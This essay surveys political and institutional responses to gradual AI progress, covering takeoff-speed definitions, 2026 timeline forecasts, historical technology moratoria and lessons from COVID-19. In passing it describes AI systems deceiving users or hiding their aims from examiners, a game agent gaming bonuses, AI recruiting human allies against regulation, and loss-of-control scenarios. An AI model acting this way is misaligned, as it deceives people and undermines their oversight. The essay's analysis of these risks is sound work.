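# Political and institutional responses to gradual AI progress

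## What is a gradual takeoff, and why would it give politics time to act?

Political and institutional responses to gradual AI progress are what voters, legislatures, regulators, courts and companies do about artificial intelligence while it is still improving. The subject is urgent mostly because many AI researchers think that systems far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended and nobody can stop them. If such systems appeared overnight, there would be almost no time for a political response. If they arrive after years in which weaker AI changes jobs, schools and wars, the public and its governments will have visible effects to react to and some time to act. They might use that time for a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the speed of developing frontier AI (the most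 capable general-purpose AI at a given time), from a short delay to an indefinite ban. Some writers predict that societies will restrain AI by default. How much time there would be depends on what "gradual" means, and people have used the word in quite different ways.

### What counts as gradual

A "takeoff" is AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a gradual takeoff, AI transforms the economy and daily life over years before it far exceeds human ability. In a fast takeoff, the world looks fairly ordinary until AI is about to far exceed human ability, and the transformation then happens within days or months.

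Most of the older literature uses "slow" where this definition uses "gradual", which has caused confusion. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The "slow" takeoff that most people now argue about would be moderate on his scale.

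That usage comes from Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2018 he proposed a definition that anyone could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Four years of growth at 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent, followed by a year at 100 percent, is a slow takeoff because output has already doubled before the final year. Four years at 3 percent followed by a year at 100 percent is a fast takeoff because output has risen by only 13 percent before the final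 year. People would know that something very odd was going on if growth reached 30 percent a year, but they might not if it stayed at 3 percent.

The historical record gives some support to the slow pattern. AI Impacts estimates that, since about 3000 BC, world output has never doubled in a given number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Estimates for earlier periods are rough. Christiano expected the pattern to hold because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and a worse version of very powerful AI would still be very valuable. Someone would therefore build and sell the worse version first, probably years before the better one.

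Christiano added that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. This assumes that superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly everything, arrives on the same date either way. If that date is 2040, the 2030s look much like the 2010s in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one AI has already been upending industries for years by 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, went through the 2018 essay line by line in 2021 and called this framing disingenuous. He argued that the date of superintelligence is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so the large effects they predict may also come later. That seems right, but the date matters less for politics than the interval between effects that people can see and AI that people cannot control, and he and Christiano disagreed about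 that interval. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until, quite suddenly, everyone was dead. Christiano, a leading gradualist, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

World output is also a crude measure of takeoff speed, because it can hide rapid growth in AI while AI is still a small part of the economy. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If, to use invented numbers, the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows at 3 percent, total output rises by about 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and more than 400 percent in the fourth. Total growth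 accelerates sharply even though AI's own growth rate never changes. Partly for such reasons, some researchers prefer to measure what AI can do. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

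### More people, earlier

A gradual takeoff could help by making the danger more obvious while there is still time to act. The clearest statement of this argument concerns researchers rather than voters. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, pointed out that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the work of preventing it.

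In a slow takeoff, many of the problems show up early, in systems too weak to threaten anyone's survival. A chatbot that deceives its users is bad for business, so companies assign engineers to fix it, whether or not those engineers have ever thought about extinction. Shlegeris described today's specialists as being in "a weird collaboration across time" with many more later researchers. The specialists' job is then to guess what those researchers will miss, which Shlegeris admitted being slow to see. Several alignment techniques that had seemed clever, such as using current AI systems to help check the next systems' answers, now seemed like things any sensible company would do in some simple form anyway.

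The argument applies fairly naturally to politics. Legislators, insurers, trade unions and judges may all find reasons to act once AI affects their work, and few of them need a theory of superintelligence to do so. But Shlegeris's caveat also applies, which was the fear that the later and more numerous researchers "won't be cautious enough in some ways or won't plan ahead". A company can fix the deception that annoys customers and ignore the kind that only matters in a much stronger system. Similarly, a parliament can energetically regulate chatbots for children without ever regulating the training of frontier models.

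### The chain from visible effects to slower development

For gradual progress to end in a slowdown, or in some other change of course, several things have to happen in order:

1. AI has effects that ordinary people and officials can see.
2. Those effects make enough of them worried.
3. The worry becomes political pressure, so that politicians gain by acting or lose by not acting.
4. Governments turn the pressure into competent rules.
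5. The rules change how companies develop frontier AI.

Each of these can fail. The effects may not be visible, either because the most capable systems are being used inside the companies that build them or because, as in the invented economy above, a quantity growing very fast is still very small. Even visible effects may not worry people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025, Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on "how normal the slow takeoff feels", with AI investment at about 1 percent of GDP. Sutskever replied that people get used to things quickly, and that most of them encountered the AI boom only as dollar amounts in the news. Gradual progress may itself reduce concern, because each year in which stronger AI brings no disaster makes the people who warned of one seem a little less credible.

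People who worry about AI may not vote on it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote on the price of food. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue affects people's votes and attention, as distinct from what they think about it. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws public and political attention to a problem. It can raise salience in a day, but nobody can count on one happening in time or drawing attention to the right problem.

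Meanwhile, the AI industry grows. Policy feedback is the way a policy or an industry's growth changes who has power and what people want, which then shapes later policy. An AI boom gives investors, employees and towns a reason to want it to continue, but it can also turn people against it if they lose work to AI or live beside its data centres.

Good rules require both willing politicians and regulatory capacity. Regulatory capacity is the expertise, information, legal power, money and speed a government needs to make and enforce rules. A ministry with no engineers, or with no right to inspect a model before its release, may write a law that fails to achieve its purpose. Even a well-made law may change AI development little if companies can move the work abroad or a rival country continues its own.

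If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in three. The steps are surely not independent, since a bad enough accident could advance several at once and a rich enough lobby could hold several back. A slowdown could also happen without the full sequence, because security officials may act on secret evidence without any public demand, and a company may hold back for its own reasons. Still, the calculation suggests why "people will notice" is less reassuring than it sounds. The delays at each step also add up, so even a response that succeeds at every step would come too late if it took six years and the takeoff took four.

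### The deadline comes before the harm

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people have to act before the point of no return, after which they can no longer change the outcome, even if the harm itself comes years later. Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly held that attention belongs on "the time when you can do something about it".

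Kokotajlo gave three examples of how the chance to act could disappear. In one, a developer has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will finish their own before anyone can persuade them of the danger. Taking over the world might still take years, but the outcome is already settled. In another, fairly weak AI has spread through the economy and is so profitable that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government can take the risk seriously. The last two are political failures, and in both the AI is still weak when the chance disappears.

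In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano described another way the time to act could run out early. The leading laboratories have poor security. If one of them built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety, the system or the method for building it might well leak or be stolen, and the delay would achieve little. Slowing down may therefore become more painful from one year to the next.

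A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of possible interventions, just as the moment when a falling ball becomes impossible to stop depends on the strength of the net. The reader also argued that influence over the future is more likely to decline gradually than to disappear on a particular date. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and replied that the essay had defined the point relative to a particular group and the influence it has now. The essay had also allowed that control might be lost over several years, a possibility that later writers developed under the name of gradual disempowerment.

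The objection is more useful than damaging for politics, because it implies that each policy instrument has a last useful starting date. An emergency order may take weeks, an ordinary statute a year or several, and a treaty with inspections usually longer, so the slowest instruments need the earliest start. Kokotajlo thought that the point of no return might come years before world output completes a four-year doubling. If so, the statistics that would prove a takeoff gradual by Christiano's definition would arrive too late to serve as a warning.

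### How much time may be left

The years from 2023 to 2026 have looked gradual in several respects. AI companies released their systems in steps, the public used them, and investment rose publicly for years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped write in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. Progress on measurable quantities had been slower than in the scenario but still fast, at about 65 percent of its pace by their first estimate and about 75 percent by their revised one.

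AI progress was also faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. This matters for the chain above because it relies on public concern, and the public was among the groups that most underestimated progress.

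By Christiano's economic test, however, the slow takeoff has not begun. World output is growing by a few percent a year, far below the 19 percent the test requires.

In November 2026 many forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier in response to a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 percent. The group, the AI Futures Project, now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during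 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than give it up and keep the world's best human team. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Their predicted dates have shifted a lot. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecast that shifts by a year or more within a few months is a poor basis for a legislative calendar, whichever way it shifts next.

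Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with them about the feedback loop. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published on 27 November in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI improving AI software, on a roughly fixed stock of computers, sets off an explosion of progress in the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's middle estimate for the automation of all work is 2040, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives a good reason to be cautious about the short dates. METR measured the automation of AI research, but the two camps dispute whether AI that is superb at AI research soon becomes superb at everything else. Such AI may need data from other fields that take time to collect.

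Patel's view falls between these positions. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who is known for the slow view, told Patel in an interview that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes another remark from the interview, that the transition is very unlikely to look smooth.

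If the forecasts of short timelines are right, a period that felt gradual could still end in a fast takeoff under the 2018 definition. World output would have to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027 alone to double in the four years between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027. If Erdil is right, there is time for a slow takeoff, with years of strange and unmistakable growth.

The short forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one in three assumes that developers press on. Both estimate the time left if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI, so they would not hold if a political response succeeded. The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 sits from January 2027 to January 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers before that Congress's first year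 ends. On Erdil's middle estimate, American voters have six more congressional elections before 2040.

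## Why might societies restrain AI by default?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) predicted that governments would regulate AI broadly, and more strictly as it improved, even if the people most worried about AI did nothing more to bring that about. Barnett, a writer on the future of AI who later co-founded a company that aims to automate the whole economy, thought many stories about AI catastrophe wrongly relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In those stories, companies build more and more dangerous systems, and voters and legislators notice too late or do little.

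One of Stefan Schubert's examples was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people and the story fades from the news as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert, who had complained of "sleepwalk bias" in such scenarios since 2016, found that implausible. People understand oil spills, and one spill does not make them expect worse ones. They probably would expect worse after deaths caused by a poorly understood technology that gets stronger every year.

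### From unease to rules

Barnett argued that most people are not excited about a technology that would upend their lives, so they will demand limits once they believe it is close. He expected the early rules to deal with job losses, unreliable systems and terrorists' use of AI.

A gradual takeoff gives people reason to hold that belief, so Barnett expected attention to the risks to grow roughly in proportion to how impressive AI is. Governments can also enforce limits fairly easily at first, because progress depends on huge numbers of chips, few companies make the best ones, and large computing centres are hard to hide. If all this holds, growing capability simultaneously drives most of the steps that lead from visible effects to slower development.

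Barnett's evidence came from 2023. Although AI still had a tiny effect on the economy that year, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause, leading scientists warned publicly of extinction, Congress held a hearing, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and Britain hosted an international summit. Barnett thought impressive new language models had caused most of this. Critics in the discussion under *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* gave more credit to people who had spent years warning about AI, and one said the trend might stall or reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

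Barnett had allowed for weak early policy and expected rules to become much stricter only when AI became a larger part of people's lives. The dispute over credit is harder to settle, because nobody can know what would have happened in 2023 without the campaigners. It affects whether restraint happens "by default", because if the rules came from long preparation by a small group, they will keep coming only if some such group keeps working.

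Legal history supports a weaker version of Barnett's claim. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds that from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have marveled at each new technology, then feared it, then legislated. Dickinson dislikes the results, and argues that old law on fraud and injury could handle most new harms while new rules tend to protect the largest companies. In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI. But elevators, comic books, radio and video games all spread despite the panics about them. Barnett therefore needed a further argument to show that societies would slow a new technology and not just regulate it.

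### How a short pause could become a long one

That further argument is about how long restrictions would last. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that societies will impose legal restrictions that have no fixed end and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defined advanced AI as AI that does nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thought. Even 10 percent is high for an outcome that most scenarios of the time left out.

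He saw three ways governments could restrain AI. They could ban advanced AI, as many have banned human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they could leave AI legal but add safety requirements until hardly anyone could afford to meet them, roughly as happened with new nuclear plants in the United States.

An AI pause might be especially hard to end because nobody knows what would count as a reason to end it. If a system can hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, its makers cannot prove that it is safe. Barnett doubted that such a proof would arrive in six months and thought it might take decades or even centuries. A commentary from the National University of Singapore raised a similar difficulty about a call for a pause by Anthropic: "a pause toward what, exactly?"

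Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies could use all these improvements at once to train systems far stronger than the ones that had alarmed everyone. A longer pause would make that jump larger and more frightening to allow. This seems right, but a larger jump would also give whoever ended the pause first more to gain, and Barnett gave no strong reason to think that fear would always outweigh that temptation.

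### What became of earlier moratoria

Some scientific moratoria ended fairly soon. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed within about a year, after participants at a meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. In 2014 the United States paused funding for gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and lifted the pause three years later. Both pauses ended after the people in charge accepted rules for doing the work safely. There are no agreed rules of this kind yet for AI far beyond human ability. Even a temporary moratorium on AI could matter a great deal, because three years is a long time on the shorter AI forecasts.

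Other limits have lasted. Many countries still forbid human cloning and germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. Chinese authorities arrested the one researcher who has produced genetically modified people. Barnett also counted the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963. The process was less smooth than his summary suggests, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and set off the most powerful bomb in history that year. The 1963 treaty was therefore a second attempt at a ban, and it lasted.

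American nuclear power shows that regulation can hold back a technology without banning it. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to a "regulatory ratchet", in which requirements tightened step by step and rarely loosened, until new plants were no longer profitable. Safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The same paper suggests that requirements keep tightening because regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and no punishment for rejecting something good.

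Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues from this case that regulation fails in a predictable direction, by preventing good things along with bad ones. It supports this by claiming that since 1975 the United States has had no major nuclear accident and, until 2023, built no nuclear plants. Both claims are overstated. A reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, and plants whose construction had begun earlier kept opening, one as late as 2016. Still, American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

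Germany is Barnett's example of a pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, and by the end of May it had decided to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis. But the moratorium had an older phase-out plan behind it, which a pause on AI would not. Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, an earlier government had announced a phase-out in 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed it only months before Fukushima.

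Austria is a clearer case. Its parliament voted unanimously for a nuclear plant, but in 1978 voters rejected the finished plant before it had ever run. Parliament then banned nuclear power until 1998, and in 1997 it voted unanimously to stay nuclear-free.

Restraint can also weaken over time, as it has with nuclear power. As of 2026, only Germany and Lithuania have closed all their working reactors and have no plan to restart or replace them. Italy, Kazakhstan and Taiwan also closed theirs, but Italy and Kazakhstan now want new ones and Taiwan plans to restart several. In a March 2025 poll, 55 percent of Germans wanted the closed plants back.

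Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collected a much broader set of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early national computer network. Maas found that fear of danger was clearly the reason in only a few cases. Cost, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic bargaining ended many others. The cases are therefore less useful as evidence of prudence, but they show that technologies that look inevitable often fail to appear.

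### Did those technologies offer less?

The most obvious objection is that AI is worth more than anything on these lists, and to more powerful people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries forgo $1 billion to $10 billion a year by resisting nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) says the loss could be tens of billions of dollars a year, along with thousands or tens of thousands of lives. Investment in AI in the United States is about 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year. Investment is not the same as benefit, but companies are unlikely to spend that much unless they expect larger returns.

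Geoengineering is a weaker reply to this objection than its economic value suggests, because nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. Reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth to limit global warming could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even small experiments. Much of the value of nuclear power is likewise cleaner air for everybody, whereas AI companies can charge their customers directly. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would have profited the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

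AI also produces returns sooner. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later. Politicians who restrict AI therefore give up gains that they and their voters can already see.

Barnett later argued against his own historical examples. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job. They consider cloning weak evidence because it would take many decades to give any country an advantage. They think a better comparison is nuclear weapons, which had no substitute and which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They conclude that people can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming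 economic or military gains, but cannot forgo it.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because a delay of more than ten years would satisfy Barnett's 2023 definition. The authors also have an interest in the conclusion, since their company is working towards full automation and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute that societies can still influence which technologies come first.

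Even nuclear weapons have been only partly restrained. About ten countries have them, far fewer than could, and no one has exploded a larger bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961. AI Impacts infers that it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread, because countries that copy a weapon already know that it works and what it is good for. That would favour acting before the most dangerous AI exists. States can also break the treaties they sign, as the Soviet Union did when it went on developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. Whether rival states would keep to limits on AI is a large, separate question.

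### What the lists leave out

A list of successful restraints cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. Barnett and his co-authors list several failures. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Their list has the opposite bias because it favors failures.

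Maas points out that restraint looks rarer than it is because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that were only proposed. When a government drops a promising project, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but many still need proper study, and some may turn out not to be examples of it. For instance, Maas's essay blamed the early decline of electric cars partly on a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, and one reader replied that poor batteries explain it better. Many of the cases also involve only one or two countries, so they may show who fell behind rather than whether the world slowed down.

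Nobody has counted attempts and successes together, so the record supports only a rough ordering, not a percentage like Barnett's. Societies have restrained technologies that had good substitutes, paid off slowly or spread their benefits thinly. There are few if any clear cases of a long global halt to a technology that made its owners rich within a few years. AI Impacts is much more hopeful than the 2025 essay, but it also denies that effective bans happen by default and attributes the successful ones to "a concerted effort".

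AI may also require more thorough restraint than nuclear power did. Two reactors are about twice as risky as one, so a policy that stops most reactors removes most of the danger. But if a single very capable AI system could endanger the whole world, a policy that stopped nine out of ten such systems might achieve little. The nuclear ratchet also worked partly by stopping engineers from learning by building reactors, whereas AI developers can learn a good deal in their own laboratories without releasing anything.

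### Why Barnett did not want a long pause

Barnett considered this outcome fairly likely but argued against it, mainly because he worried about enforcement. Tax havens survive because a country that undercuts the others attracts their capital, and a country that broke a ban on AI could gain far more. The ban would also become harder to enforce every year. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. If both rates applied to frontier AI, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $10,000 in ten years. Inspectors would start with a few data centres but eventually have to monitor anyone with a decent computer. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state,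 and that the damage to institutions could outlast the pause.

Barnett also argued that an indefinite delay would deprive people alive now of benefits including treatments for disease and ageing and a great deal of wealth, in return for protection from a catastrophe for which he thought the evidence was thin. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, which suggested to him that giving AI human values was easier than older arguments had assumed. Understanding morality does not guarantee acting on it, and Barnett accepted that an AI might deceive people about its aims, but he thought this too speculative to justify an indefinite delay. He preferred licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance.

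AI Impacts disputes that a pause would require a police state, because innovation happens in a few places that are hard to build, and when regulation crushes one of them, it seldom reappears in another country. Algorithms would improve much more slowly if investors and researchers moved to other fields, so the ten-year calculation above is too pessimistic about an effective ban. Several technologies have stalled worldwide for about 50 years under ordinary institutions. One critic replied to Barnett that people and governments would rather abandon a pause than accept totalitarianism to preserve it. That would make tyranny less likely, but it also means the pause might not last.

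### Two forecasts to check

Barnett estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt rules requiring sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to question a model after altering its internal workings, for example, or have a second model judge whether it is lying. Barnett's range rises to 75 to 94 percent if AI that transforms the economy arrives before 2035. One critic bet that such rules would come but expected deception to remain mostly unsolved.

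Barnett's other forecast was that public attention to AI's risks would keep growing with capability and eventually exceed attention to inflation and climate change. He set no date, so low attention in any one year doesn't refute the forecast. But AI has improved enormously since 2023, and if attention grows in proportion, polls that ask people which issues matter most to them should already show a large rise in concern about AI.

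When a critic proposed forecasts about public opinion, Barnett answered that regulation could be strict in 2028 even if fewer than 10 percent of Americans called AI the most important issue. Governments already closely regulate many industries, such as aviation, that few people base their votes on. But his answer weakens his original argument, which began with people demanding limits. If strict rules arrive without that demand, the pressure for them will have to come from officials, experts or companies.

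## Why might institutions respond late even after years of warning?

Barnett's forecast requires governments to react while they can still change the outcome. Almost every government had to do this in 2020, when COVID-19 arrived after years of warnings about pandemics. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) draws a pessimistic lesson from their responses.

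Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, considered three supposed advantages of a gradual takeoff: institutions can learn from experience with weaker AI, they can act on warning signs, and people have time to agree that the problem is serious. She argued that the pandemic offered the same advantages and most institutions wasted them.

### What governments did with their warnings

Governments had experience with a dangerous coronavirus from the 2003 SARS outbreak. Krakovna argued that they failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without feeling ill.

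Britain planned for an influenza pandemic for years but was not ready for Covid-19, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). Officials never properly tested their only strategy, which dated from 2011, and they eventually abandoned it. They also had no system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected that they could expand quickly. Yet in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. In *Module 2 Report* (2025), the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that misleading assurances of readiness were part of the reason ministers underestimated the threat.

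*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* finds that countries with experience of SARS did better against COVID-19. *Effective COVID-19 Control*, which compares Asian governments, finds that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore were the quickest to act at the start. But *Why were some countries more successful than others* identifies countries that did badly despite having been through epidemics, and others that did well without that experience. Experience probably helps most where a government already has the capacity to use it.

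Warning signs did not help much either. Many experts had predicted a pandemic, but by 2020 the stockpiles of protective equipment built up after the 2009 swine flu had run down, according to the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The panel concluded that too many countries spent the next month waiting to see what would happen. The British governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, but they did not impose a lockdown until 23 March. Hallett estimates that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

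Agreement that COVID-19 was serious also came late. People were still calling it "just like the flu" in March 2020, so acting in time meant acting before most people agreed and risking looking hysterical. Krakovna saw the same pattern in AI, where people who dismiss the danger pass for prudent sceptics and each new advance stops counting as "real" AI once it exists. In a later discussion, she imagined that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some owners would worry more about AI, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

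She concluded that it was not clear a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent by the time general AI arrived, though she called the essay fairly speculative. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, slow takeoff is indeed not safer in every way, but it is still more likely to go well.

Krakovna later added examples from the rest of the pandemic. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Britain and Canada banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. The virus may have escaped from a laboratory, yet she knew of no significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research. (The United States restricted federal funding for it in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.) But she thought governments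 had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers that resemble earlier ones.

### More time, and a danger that people can prevent

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the essay for a newsletter, agreed that governments should have responded better to COVID-19 but doubted that they would fail in the same way with AI. He estimated that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus whose cases double every few days, but it would be quick in a gradual takeoff, where he expected people to have several years to make the important decisions. He conceded that AI might never cause the kind of crisis that makes governments act quickly.

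Matthew Barnett made a related objection three years before his own essay on the social response to AI. He argued that a virus that appears from nowhere resembles a fast takeoff, whereas the effects of gradual AI would be as obvious as cars are to anyone who goes outside. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the events of 2020 better matched a takeoff lasting months, and that a slow takeoff should be compared to the state of readiness before 2020. Her point is also a good answer to Shah. His two months measure how fast governments moved in an emergency, but governments had already had well over a decade since SARS to prepare.

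Shah's second argument was that people can decide not to deploy a dangerous AI system, whereas they cannot stop every new virus from appearing and so have to limit the damage. Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed but pointed out that nobody can prevent them all. He is right about this difference, which is probably the best reason for optimism in the exchange. But prevention has to happen before a disaster, and before the pandemic governments were reluctant to pay even for masks.

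Shah also expected AI to bring few new kinds of problem late in the process. Stronger systems would do more damage, but the causes of misalignment would stay much the same, so researchers could study them in weaker systems. A commenter, Raemon, replied that governments had mishandled problems they already understood, citing American regulators who obstructed the expansion of testing and hospitals that were slow to reuse protective equipment when a shortage was plainly coming. Shah conceded that this weakened his point about new problems, but he kept his other two.

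Another question in this debate is what counts as having met a problem before. An AI system playing a boat-racing game once went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. The lesson could be as narrow as a fact about one level of one game, or as broad as the fact that AI systems sometimes fail to do what people want, a problem whose solution would solve alignment. A useful lesson lies somewhere between the two. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, British planners drew their lesson too narrowly and prepared for influenza. Governments and charities found a more useful one after the Ebola epidemic, when they set up a coalition, CEPI, to fund early vaccine work on a range of diseases. The Independent Panel found that CEPI was sponsoring some of the first COVID-19 vaccine candidates by 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 cases.

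Shah had limited confidence in institutions. He put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50, because he thought people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected the issue to become politicised, and thought dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" who would help block an effective response. He therefore argued that making institutions more competent would require reforming democratic politics, which he thought must be hard because nobody had done it yet. Krakovna agreed that it was hard, but suggested that powerful but not fully general AI might help people do it.

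Politicisation seems to be the most serious problem for Shah's view, because extra years help only if people use them to move towards agreement. Masks and vaccines became partisan issues even though nobody profited from the virus. AI, by contrast, has an industry with reasons to defend it, regardless of whether AI systems can persuade people themselves.

### Why small steps are hard to oppose

A pandemic also gives governments fairly clear points at which to act. Some countries locked down when infections passed a set level or when hospitals were nearly full. AI progress has no comparable threshold, because AI improves on many measures at once, people disagree about which of them matter, and each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last.

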